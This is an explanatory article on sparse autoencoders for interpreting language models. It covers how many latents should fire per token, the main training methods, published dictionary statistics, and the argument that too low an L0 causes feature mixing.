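# How sparse a dictionary must be for its features to be interpretable

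## Sparse dictionaries and the number of latents active per token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, so that people can interpret those states. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry has its own unit in the SAE, called a latent, that either fires on a given piece of text or stays at zero. If each latent responds to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, the list of latents that fire is also a description of what the language model represents at that point in the text.

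Sparse dictionary learning is a method in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Its descriptions are short only if few latents fire on each token (a word or a fragment of a word). In many published dictionaries, fifty or a hundred latents fire on each token, and in some about three hundred do. Researchers disagree about how many is too many, and some doubt that the count is the right thing to look at.

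### Activations and superposition

A language model turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and the running total passed between layers is called the residual stream. Each layer also contains simpler units called neurons, which have their own outputs. The values in the residual stream and the neuron outputs are all activations, and an SAE can work on any of them.

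Collecting the text on which a single neuron is most active and looking for what the examples have in common often fails to explain what the neuron represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and call a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

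A likely cause is superposition. The activation space of a layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent each of several thousand features (concepts) as its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference whenever two features are active together. The interference stays small as long as few features are active at once, and many features are rare. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data Bricken and colleagues used.

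Rarity also makes it possible to undo the superposition. If 512 activations come from a sum over 4,096 directions, there are far more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sums fit. The problem has a usable answer only if the sum must have few terms, which is the basic reason an SAE has to be sparse. Mathematicians study this kind of problem as compressed sensing.

Sparsity does not guarantee one meaning per unit. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. This can happen because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss than a neuron that fires for a single feature. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token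 correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues argue that an SAE is less prone to this problem because it minimises squared error instead of next-token loss.

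### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation vector with $n$ entries and $M$ for the number of latents, the width of the dictionary. $M$ is usually many times larger than $n$. The SAE has two halves:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

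The encoder, on the left, computes each latent's pre-activation by taking a weighted sum of the activations and adding a bias. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. In the original design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is a list of $M$ numbers, only a few of them nonzero. The decoder has one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value, then adds up the results and a constant to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

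Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, or $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ for short. The second penalises descriptions that are not sparse, and the researcher chooses its weight $\lambda$. For a dictionary of a given width, a sparser description generally gives a worse reconstruction, so lowering the second term tends to raise the first. The latents often turn out to be interpretable, but this is an empirical finding, since neither term measures meaning.

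The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues examined, one of 4,096 in their main dictionary, illustrates how readable a latent can be. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which it fires, against 0.13% of all tokens. The share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its value is above 5.

### How researchers set the sparsity

Ideally, training would penalise the number of latents that fire, but that number jumps from one whole value to the next, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The early SAEs instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, $S(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_i f_i$. This penalty has a slope and pushes many latents to zero, but it also shrinks the latents that should fire, which damages the reconstruction. The SAE can also reduce the penalty without changing its output. If it halves a latent's value and doubles the length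 of its direction, the output is the same but the penalty on that latent is halved. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length one; Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each value in the penalty by the length of its direction. With either version, the researcher picks the penalty weight $\lambda$ and finds out only after training how many latents fire.

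TopK lets researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of guessing which sparsity penalty will produce it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the $k$ largest latents on each token, set the others to zero, and train on reconstruction error. They used the method at OpenAI to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its drawback is that a token carrying little information gets as many latents as one carrying a lot.

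*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the rule that each token has $k$ active latents. The method pools the latent activations from a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest, so the number of active latents per token is $k$ only on average. Some tokens had a single active latent and others more than 80, with the marker that opens each sequence among the lowest. After training there is no batch to pool over, so a single fixed cut-off, estimated from the training batches, is used instead. The method lowered reconstruction error at the same average number of active latents, but the paper did not test whether people find the latents easier to interpret.

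In the JumpReLU design from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$, learned during training. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. With a plain ReLU, a latent often fires when its concept is absent because its pre-activation is slightly above zero. Lowering the bias removes these false positives but also reduces every genuine activation, whereas a threshold removes them without changing the genuine activations.

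They also penalise the count itself, $\lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ stands for the number of non-zero entries. The count has no slope on any single token, but its average over many tokens does, and one can estimate that slope from the tokens whose pre-activations fall close to the threshold. The derivative of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

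Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, $p_i$ is the probability density of $\pi_i$, and $I_i$ measures how much worse the reconstruction gets if the latent does not fire. The expression is zero, and the threshold settles, where borderline firings reduce the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average. So $\lambda$ acts as a penalty per active latent, in units of reconstruction error.

Hitting a particular count this way is still awkward, because it requires trying several penalty coefficients. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a quadratic penalty instead, proportional to $(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L_0^\star)^2$, which pushes the count towards a target $L_0^\star$ from both sides. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two families by training with TopK and then replacing the fixed number with a threshold at which $K$ latents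 fire on average.

In a plain TopK dictionary, a count of 50 means that exactly 50 latents are active on every token. In the others, it means that an average of 50 are active, and the number may vary widely from token to token.

### L0 and activation density

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token, $L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. The activation density of a single latent is the share of tokens on which it fires, $p_i = P(f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0)$. L0 counts latents for each token, density counts tokens for each latent, and both are tallies of the same firings. Hence

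$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0]\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

This holds no matter how strongly the latents are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Dividing $L_0$ by the dictionary width $M$ gives the mean density, $L_0/M$.

A dictionary can be extremely sparse in proportion to its size and still leave a reader with hundreds of latents to look up for one token. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200, the average latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens (200/32,768). The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 33,554,432 latents, of which fewer than 300 fire on an average token, so its mean density is below 0.001%. About 65% of those latents are dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Excluding them raises the bound to about 0.003%.

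L0 and the proportion of latents active diverge further as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and the bound of 300 active latents per token applies to all three. If L0 were fixed at 300, the proportion of active latents would be 32 times smaller in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest, but a reader would still have just as many active latents to examine per token.

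The list of active latents also gets long quickly. At an L0 of 300, a 100-token paragraph produces 30,000 firings at one layer of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traces computations through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using latents from published SAEs. Only latents that respond differently to an input and to a corrupted version of it can receive a score, but that still leaves roughly 10,700 to 31,100 per example. The analysis then keeps a top percentage of them.

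L0 is an average, so it doesn't show how often individual latents fire. Their densities vary by orders of magnitude; Bricken and colleagues report a typical range from one token in a thousand to one in a million. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, as much as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in ten thousand. A small number of dense latents (those that fire on more than about 10% of tokens) can therefore make up a noticeable part of the total. L0 also counts weak and strong firings equally, so for the Arabic latent it includes weak firings that are mostly about something other than Arabic.

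A low L0 alone does not make a dictionary informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reach perfect reconstruction with $k = 1$ by having an entry for every possible activation vector. Each token would then have a one-item description, but we would learn nothing from it because the dictionary would be as complicated as the data.

### Counts in published dictionaries

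Researchers at first settled on fairly small values of L0, the number of latents active per token. In May 2024, two days after Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) compared Anthropic's figure of "fewer than 300" with a rule of thumb Burget had seen before, "20-100 for most models". Joseph Bloom, an SAE researcher who had been repeating the rule himself, replied that the true number might be very high, or that the weakly active latents might contribute so little to the reconstruction that they do no harm in practice. He was not sure whether L0 should be higher or lower, and he warned against copying the statistic without a reason.

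Even with the higher number of active latents, the Claude dictionaries do not fully describe the activations. They explain at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

Most later public releases used lower values. Llama Scope uses a $K$ of 50 for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses targets of 10 and 100 at every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and 10, 50 and 150 at four selected depths. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses 50 and 100 for all layers of seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 80 and 160 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

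Dictionaries trained for a single project vary more in the number of latents active per token. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses a $K$ of 64. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), on spatial reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B, reports L0 values between 219 and 301 with an ordinary L1 penalty and describes them as successful sparsity. These values show that counts in the hundreds remain in use, but they are weak evidence about what a well-trained dictionary needs. Each of those SAEs was trained on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors.

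| Source | Language model | Width | L0 or K | Mean density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | fewer than 300 | under 0.03% to under 0.001% |
| He and colleagues, *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K, 128K | 50 | 0.04% to 0.15% |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 16K to 1 million | 10 to 150 | 0.001% to 0.9% |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | 32K to 128K | 50, 100 | 0.06% to 0.3% |
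| He and colleagues, *Discovering Millions* | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | 0.1% to 1% |
| *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* | the study's writing model | 82,944 | 64 | 0.08% |
| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | Qwen2.5-7B | 114,688 | 219 to 301 | 0.2% to 0.3% |

The mean densities (L0 divided by width) differ by a factor of about a thousand across the table, while the counts differ by a factor of 30.

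### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Whether 50 or 300 active latents are too many depends on what one wants from them, and "interpretable" can mean several things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that people make about latents. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support another.

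The most modest claim is that a description predicts when a latent fires. A person, or more often a language model, writes a description such as "fires on Arabic script", which passes if a judge can use it to tell which new texts activate the latent. Automated interpretability scores measure roughly this. A latent can pass without revealing anything about what the model under study has learned. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights, its latents got a higher median automated score than those from the trained model, largely because many of them each fired on a single token and were easy to describe.

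A stronger claim is that a latent matches a feature the model itself represents. Researchers can check this directly only in synthetic data, where they put the features in themselves. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $K = 20$ active latents but 23.4% with $K = 50$. The true features of a language model are unknown, and the argument that common L0 values are too low rests partly on inference from synthetic cases.

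To test the claim that a latent takes part in the model's computation, researchers usually change the latent and check whether the output changes as expected, but even a successful test can mislead. The survey describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a direction has two components. One tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, and the other affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing the direction carries the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer by a route that the unedited model never uses.

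Finally, a latent may be useful for a task regardless of how it does on the other three criteria. The Qwen Team found a latent for Chinese in a model that kept slipping into Chinese when prompted in English, suppressed it, and got English answers. Usefulness depends on the goal, since a search engine that should match documents across languages needs to ignore the language of a text. It also depends on the alternatives. On a benchmark for controlling output language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 42.3 for an SAE-based method and 84.5 for a simpler one that works on the raw activations, although the two used different layers.

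One L0 need not be best for all of these. Predictable firing is a property of individual latents, and a dictionary can have many active latents that are each easy to describe. Matching real features plausibly requires about as many active latents as there are active features. An account of the computation is worse if the active latents leave more out, which is a reason to have more of them, but it is also worse if it is longer, which is a reason to have fewer. For a practical task, only performance on that task matters.

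Gao and colleagues saw this divergence in their dictionaries. As they raised the number of active latents, $k$, explanations in terms of short token patterns got worse. But single latents became better at picking out known concepts such as sentiment, and the effects of removing a latent became concentrated on fewer output tokens. These trends stopped holding only when $k$ approached the number of dimensions in the activation vector. Below that point, someone who wants latents with simple descriptions would choose a smaller $k$ among these dictionaries than someone who wants to find a known concept in a single latent.

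## The case for as few active latents as possible

The simplest answer is that as few latents should fire on a token as the reconstruction allows. *Faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals*, a LessWrong post on measuring SAE quality, gives the rule of thumb that latents start to make sense to people only when the code is sparse. The reasons for this view concern the world, the mathematics of decoding and the time people need to read the result.

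### Rarity, decoding and the reader's burden

Bricken and colleagues appeal to a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse, or absent most of the time. The features found in language models seem to fit this pattern. But even if each feature is rare, many can be active at once. If a model had a million features, each active on one token in ten thousand, an average token would still have 100 active features. So the hypothesis is a good reason to expect most latents to have a low activation density, but a weaker reason to expect a low L0.

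The mathematical argument is that an SAE can identify which features are present only if few of them are. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. Suppose that its features have random directions of length one, and that $k$ of them are active, each with a value of 1. A crude way to check for a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The result is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, plus noise from the other active features with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/768}$. With 10 active features, the noise is about 0.11, which hardly matters. With 300, it is about 0.62, and absent features will often look present.

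An SAE learns its encoder weights, so it can do better than this, but each latent still depends on a single weighted sum and a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder this simple because they worried that a stronger sparse-coding algorithm might recover features that the language model cannot access.

However, the noise depends on how many features the language model has active, which the researcher's choice of L0 doesn't change. The argument shows that the model's own code has to be sparse for an SAE to work, but it gives no reason to make the SAE sparser than that code.

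There is better evidence that L0 can be too high. When $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the $k$ directions along which they vary most, much as principal component analysis does, and using those directions on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues found many dense latents in some of their GPT-2 small dictionaries from about $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$, where the latents also seemed noticeably less interpretable. This rules out very high values of L0 but doesn't help anyone choose between 20 and 100.

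Having few active latents also helps the person interpreting them, who can check ten on a token but not 300. For human judgements of their latents, Bricken and colleagues had one team member score 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. They called the work labour-intensive and the sample small, yet nearly twice as many latents fire on a single token when L0 is 300. Latents sometimes have to be read together, too. Their Arabic-script latent fails to fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. The number of pairs to consider rises from 45 with ten active latents to 44,850 with 300.

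The work of interpreting many active latents is easy to overstate, though. Each latent needs describing only once, so the work of writing descriptions grows with the width of the dictionary, and only the work of reading them grows with L0. A reader could also train a dictionary with a large $k$ and look at just the ten strongest latents on each token. Gao and colleagues found that this works fairly well for TopK dictionaries, since the strongest latents give a rough reconstruction and each further one improves it, up to the $k$ used in training.

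Shortening the list also has a drawback. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) tests dictionaries trained with $k = 128$ by keeping only the strongest 64 or 32 latents. Many more latents then fire less than once in 100,000 tokens in ordinary TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries than in a dictionary trained for all the smaller values of $k$ at once. The reader's burden is therefore a good reason to display few latents. Whether it is also a reason to train with few depends on how much the shortened list leaves out.

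### Describing latents with short token patterns

The main measurements in favour of few active latents come from Gao and colleagues, who applied Neuron to Graph (N2G) to their dictionaries for GPT-2 small. N2G describes a latent with a set of token patterns, which a program can check against text with far less computation than a language model needs to score descriptions.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, designed the method for single neurons. Suppose that a neuron fires on the last word of "don't stop" and "can't stop". N2G builds its description as follows:

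1. It takes a text that activates the neuron strongly and finds the token with the highest activation, here "stop".
2. It discards the earlier text and adds it back one token at a time, moving leftwards, until the activation on "stop" is at least half of what it was in the full text. This might leave "we can't stop".
3. It replaces each remaining context token with a padding token. If the activation falls a lot, as it would for "can't", the token is important. Otherwise it becomes a wildcard.
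4. It asks DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, for likely substitutes for the important tokens. A substitute such as "don't" stays if the neuron still fires at half strength or more.
5. It merges the resulting patterns into a tree that starts at the firing token and runs backwards through the context. Each complete path stores the activation to predict when a text matches it.

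The tree predicts where the neuron will fire in new text, so one can measure its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted firings that occur. The pattern "stop" alone would have perfect recall for this neuron but poor precision, since it also matches "bus stop".

Foote and colleagues built each tree from ten of a neuron's twenty most activating texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted the neuron as firing only when its activation exceeded half its maximum. The trees' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 in the first layer of a six-layer model and 0.37 in the last. A list of tokens that had previously activated the neuron scored 0.53 and 0.27 in the same layers. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to more abstract concepts, which exact tokens capture less well.

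Gao and colleagues used a modified version of this method on SAE latents. They built the patterns from a random sample of up to 16 firings and measured recall on another 16, so weak firings counted as much as strong ones. The average latent was generally easier to describe in dictionaries with more latents and fewer active ones. The exception was a dictionary of 2,048 latents with $k = 512$. Its latents fire on a quarter of all tokens on average, and a latent that fires on almost every token is easy to describe.

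Good descriptions of single latents could still add up to a poor account of the model, so Gao and colleagues also tested whole dictionaries. They replaced the real value $a$ of every latent with the value $s$ that N2G predicted, multiplied by a constant

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

which is the choice that minimises $\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2]$. They decoded the result, put it in place of the activations at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

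Wider and sparser dictionaries gave a lower loss. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. But a bigram model is a weak baseline, and the model still lost most of what the dictionary preserved with its real values.

I think this is the best evidence for the view, because a dictionary can fail the test either by leaving out information or by having latents that are hard to describe. Extra active latents generally improve the model's predictions when the real values are used, but with the N2G values, the dictionaries with fewer active latents did better. The N2G patterns therefore couldn't capture the extra information in the less sparse dictionaries.

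However, the result depends heavily on which patterns N2G can express. A latent that responds to a sentiment, or to one idea in several languages, may be consistent and still have no short token pattern. Sparse training may also favour latents that N2G can describe. A dictionary can represent the word "the" in a physics text with two latents, one for "the" and one for physics, or with a single latent for the combination. The second option uses fewer active latents, and the combined latent is probably easier to describe with tokens than one that fires throughout physics texts.

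One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. They suggested that their L1 penalty might favor sparsity too strongly, although they also thought that the language model itself probably represents some of these combinations of "the" and a context. On Gao and colleagues' other measures, such as finding a known concept in a single latent, having more active latents improved the results.

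### Weak firings

Another argument for a low L0 is that many of the firings it removes are misleading. For example, Arabic makes up 98% of the Arabic-script latent's strongest firings but only 25% of its weakest. Someone who sees "Arabic script" in a list of active latents and concludes that the text is Arabic will usually be right if the firing is strong and usually wrong if it is very weak.

Other latents show the same pattern. Bricken and colleagues had their annotator judge each latent at evenly spaced levels of activation, and the interpretations fit better at the stronger levels. This may be because a latent's direction lies at a slight angle to the feature it should capture, so it also responds weakly to other things. Gao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 small that has a value of about 14.7 on the first token of a text. It also activates on about 30% of tokens, mostly at much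 lower values, and they could not interpret those weaker activations.

Weak activations can also distort comparisons that count active latents regardless of strength. In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee found that a text and its translation share a larger proportion of their active latents as the text gets longer. One of their hypotheses is that spurious small activations dominate the measure, either because the model has low confidence or because the dictionary is imperfect.

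Weak firings are still informative. Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of all tokens, so even a share of 25% is about 190 times what one would expect by chance. Weak firings also do less harm than one would expect from their number, because most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text, and in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, larger activations have larger effects on the output. A reader who can see the activation values can also discount the small ones.

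If the latents stayed the same, a higher L0 would mostly add weaker firings. In a JumpReLU dictionary, a lower sparsity penalty lets in firings that contribute less to the reconstruction. In a TopK dictionary, going from $k = 32$ to $k = 64$ adds the latents ranked 33rd to 64th on each token, which are weaker than the first 32 by definition. But a dictionary trained with a different $k$ has different latents. A latent ranked 50th on a token may also be close to its own maximum, in which case its label could be entirely accurate.

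A direct test would be to train dictionaries of the same width at several values of L0 and measure how specific the firings are at each strength. Neither Gao and colleagues nor *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* did this. The latter compares automated interpretability scores for dictionaries trained with $k = 32$ and $k = 128$, but doesn't separate weak firings from strong ones.

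Gao and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by comparing TopK with ReLU dictionaries. At the same width and a similar L0, N2G patterns had more than 1.5 times higher recall for TopK latents than for ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision. Recall rises when fewer firings fall outside the pattern, so they took this as evidence that TopK removes spurious firings by, in effect, setting small activations to zero. This supports the idea that weak firings make latents harder to describe. It also shows that removing some of them doesn't require lowering L0.

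### A dictionary with one active latent

Taken literally, "as few as possible" means one active latent per activation vector. An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly this way. A finite dictionary could do much the same by storing each of the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues trained on as a separate entry.

A dictionary with a separate latent for every context explains nothing because its latents are never reused. Two Arabic sentences would have no latents in common, and the only way to describe a latent would be to quote the text that activates it. That description would still be very easy to write, because each latent fires in exactly one context. Gao and colleagues' N2G results are consistent with this, since latents got easier to describe as dictionaries became wider and sparser. Wider dictionaries start to split general latents into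 narrower ones long before they reach this extreme.

Defenders of low counts can reply that they never meant sparsity to be the only goal. One should fix the width at some $M_0$, decide how much reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is acceptable, and only then make L0 as small as possible:

$$\min\; L_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M = M_0, \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \le \varepsilon$$

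Gao and colleagues give a related reason for holding the width fixed. A wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily, so comparing errors across widths is unfair. Fixing the width also rules out the extreme case of one active latent at a time for most purposes, because a dictionary with 32,768 latents could then represent only 32,768 directions and its error would be far too high.

The answer now depends on $\varepsilon$. At a fixed width, error falls as more latents fire, so the smallest acceptable L0 is the one at which error drops below the chosen limit. But there is no agreed limit, and the same error can look small or large depending on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model kept 98.2% of the performance it would lose if those activations were set to zero. But it predicted text only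 as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Judged by the first figure, an even sparser dictionary seems acceptable, but the second suggests that this one already leaves out too much.

Bricken and colleagues had hoped to avoid such a choice by picking the dictionary that needed the least total information to describe its latents and the remaining error. This total generally did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. Some dictionaries with an L0 in the hundreds also had lower totals than sparser ones, so minimising the total did not consistently favour fewer active latents.

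The reply also assumes that an overly sparse dictionary is incomplete but its latents are as readable as ever. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues instead that when L0 is too low, the latents themselves mix correlated features.

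## The case for a correct number set by the model

In *Sparse but Wrong*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso suppose that a language model has a certain number of features active on an average token, the true L0. They also suppose that an SAE learns those features only if its own L0 matches that number. If the SAE's L0 is too low, training blends correlated features into the same latent, which is called feature mixing. If it is too high, many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, and training tends to settle on one that also mixes features.

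Their companion post on LessWrong, *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, states the claim most strongly: "The only valid L0 is the true L0 of the underlying distribution". If that is right, L0 has to be discovered, not chosen for the reader's convenience. Training with 20 active latents per token because 200 are too many to read would produce 20 latents that each represent a blend of features, rather than a shorter account of the same features.

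### Two features and one active latent

The simplest proof in *Sparse but Wrong* uses two perpendicular features, $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, each with a value of 1 when active. Only $\mathbf{f}_1$ is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%, so an average of 1.2 features are active per input. The SAE has two latents, but only the one that better matches the input can fire. Each latent uses the same unit vector $\mathbf{l}$ to encode and decode, so when it fires on an input $\mathbf{x}$, the squared error is $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - (\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$.

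Suppose the latents point exactly along the two features. Inputs with only the first feature come out perfectly, but when both features are active the SAE has to drop one of them, for an error of 1. Now turn the first latent towards the second feature, so that it points along $0.6\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.4\,\mathbf{f}_2$ (rescaled to length one):

| Active features | Probability | Error with separate latents | Error with a blended first latent |
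|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.154 |

The blended latent is never exactly right, but it cuts the average error by more than half. Training minimises this error, so it favours the blend over the correct features.

In this example, the second feature never occurs alone, so the second latent never fires after the first latent has turned. The proof holds the second latent in place, but real training could also move it. If it pointed halfway between the two features and the first latent went back to $\mathbf{f}_1$, every input would have its own latent and the error would be zero. A person could correctly label the latents "first feature" and "first feature with second feature". These latents would be much more readable than the word "mixing" suggests, and they resemble the latents for "the" in particular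 contexts that Bricken and colleagues found, but they still wouldn't form the dictionary of separate features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want.

The incentive to blend remains without the peculiarity. If the first feature alone, the second alone and the pair each make up 30% of inputs, separate latents give an average error of 0.30, while the same blended latent paired with a latent for only the second feature gives about 0.12. No choice of directions removes the error completely, because three kinds of input have to share two latents.

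### What the general theorem adds

The two-feature proof compares particular dictionaries. A second theorem in the paper applies to dictionaries very close to the correct one, for any number of features at right angles to each other and any fixed number $K$ of active latents.

Start with every latent pointing along its own feature, and tilt latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The tilt helps on inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is active but latent $j$ misses the cut, because latent $i$ now recovers a little of what the SAE was leaving out. If the features have values $m_i$ and $m_j$, the squared error on such an input falls by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On other inputs where latent $i$ fires, the tilt does harm, but the harm is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for a small enough tilt. Writing $A$ for the event that the tilt helps,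 the slope of the average loss at the correct dictionary is

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. Gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there, so a lucky initialisation would not help.

The theorem is less closely tied to the true L0 than the surrounding argument implies. Event $A$ only requires that some inputs have more than $K$ active features, regardless of the average. With five independent features that are each active 40% of the time, the average is 2, but 32% of inputs have three or more. A TopK dictionary with $K = 2$ would therefore be under the same pressure to mix features, and this would continue until $K$ reached the largest number of features ever active together. BatchTopK avoids this problem because it can use more latents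 on inputs with more active features. The support for the *average* as the right setting thus comes from experiments with BatchTopK rather than from the theorem alone.

The theorem also doesn't predict the pattern of mixing in those experiments. Feature values are positive, so the slope always favours adding some of feature $j$, whether or not the two features are correlated. In the toy models, uncorrelated features do not mix, and negatively correlated ones mix with a minus sign. The paper attributes the minus sign to $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$, but that quantity cannot be negative. A more likely reason is that the theorem leaves out the bias terms of a real SAE. A bias can make up for the average contribution of whatever the SAE omits, so a latent can then improve the reconstruction only by tracking departures from that average, and correlation measures how the two features' departures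 vary together.

### Toy models with a known true L0

The smallest experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* has five features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2, and one of them, $\mathbf{f}_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. L0 can be fractional because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. The four latents for the other features each picked up a positive component of $\mathbf{f}_0$ but no component of one another's features. With a correlation of −0.4, they picked up a negative component of $\mathbf{f}_0$ instead. The mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents resembled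 the true features so little that the researchers could no longer measure the mixing systematically.

The researchers worry most about negative mixing, because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "minus Harry Potter". Turning this latent up to edit a model would also push the activations in the opposite direction to Harry Potter, which may not represent anything in the model. They suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of editing with SAEs, though they did not test it.

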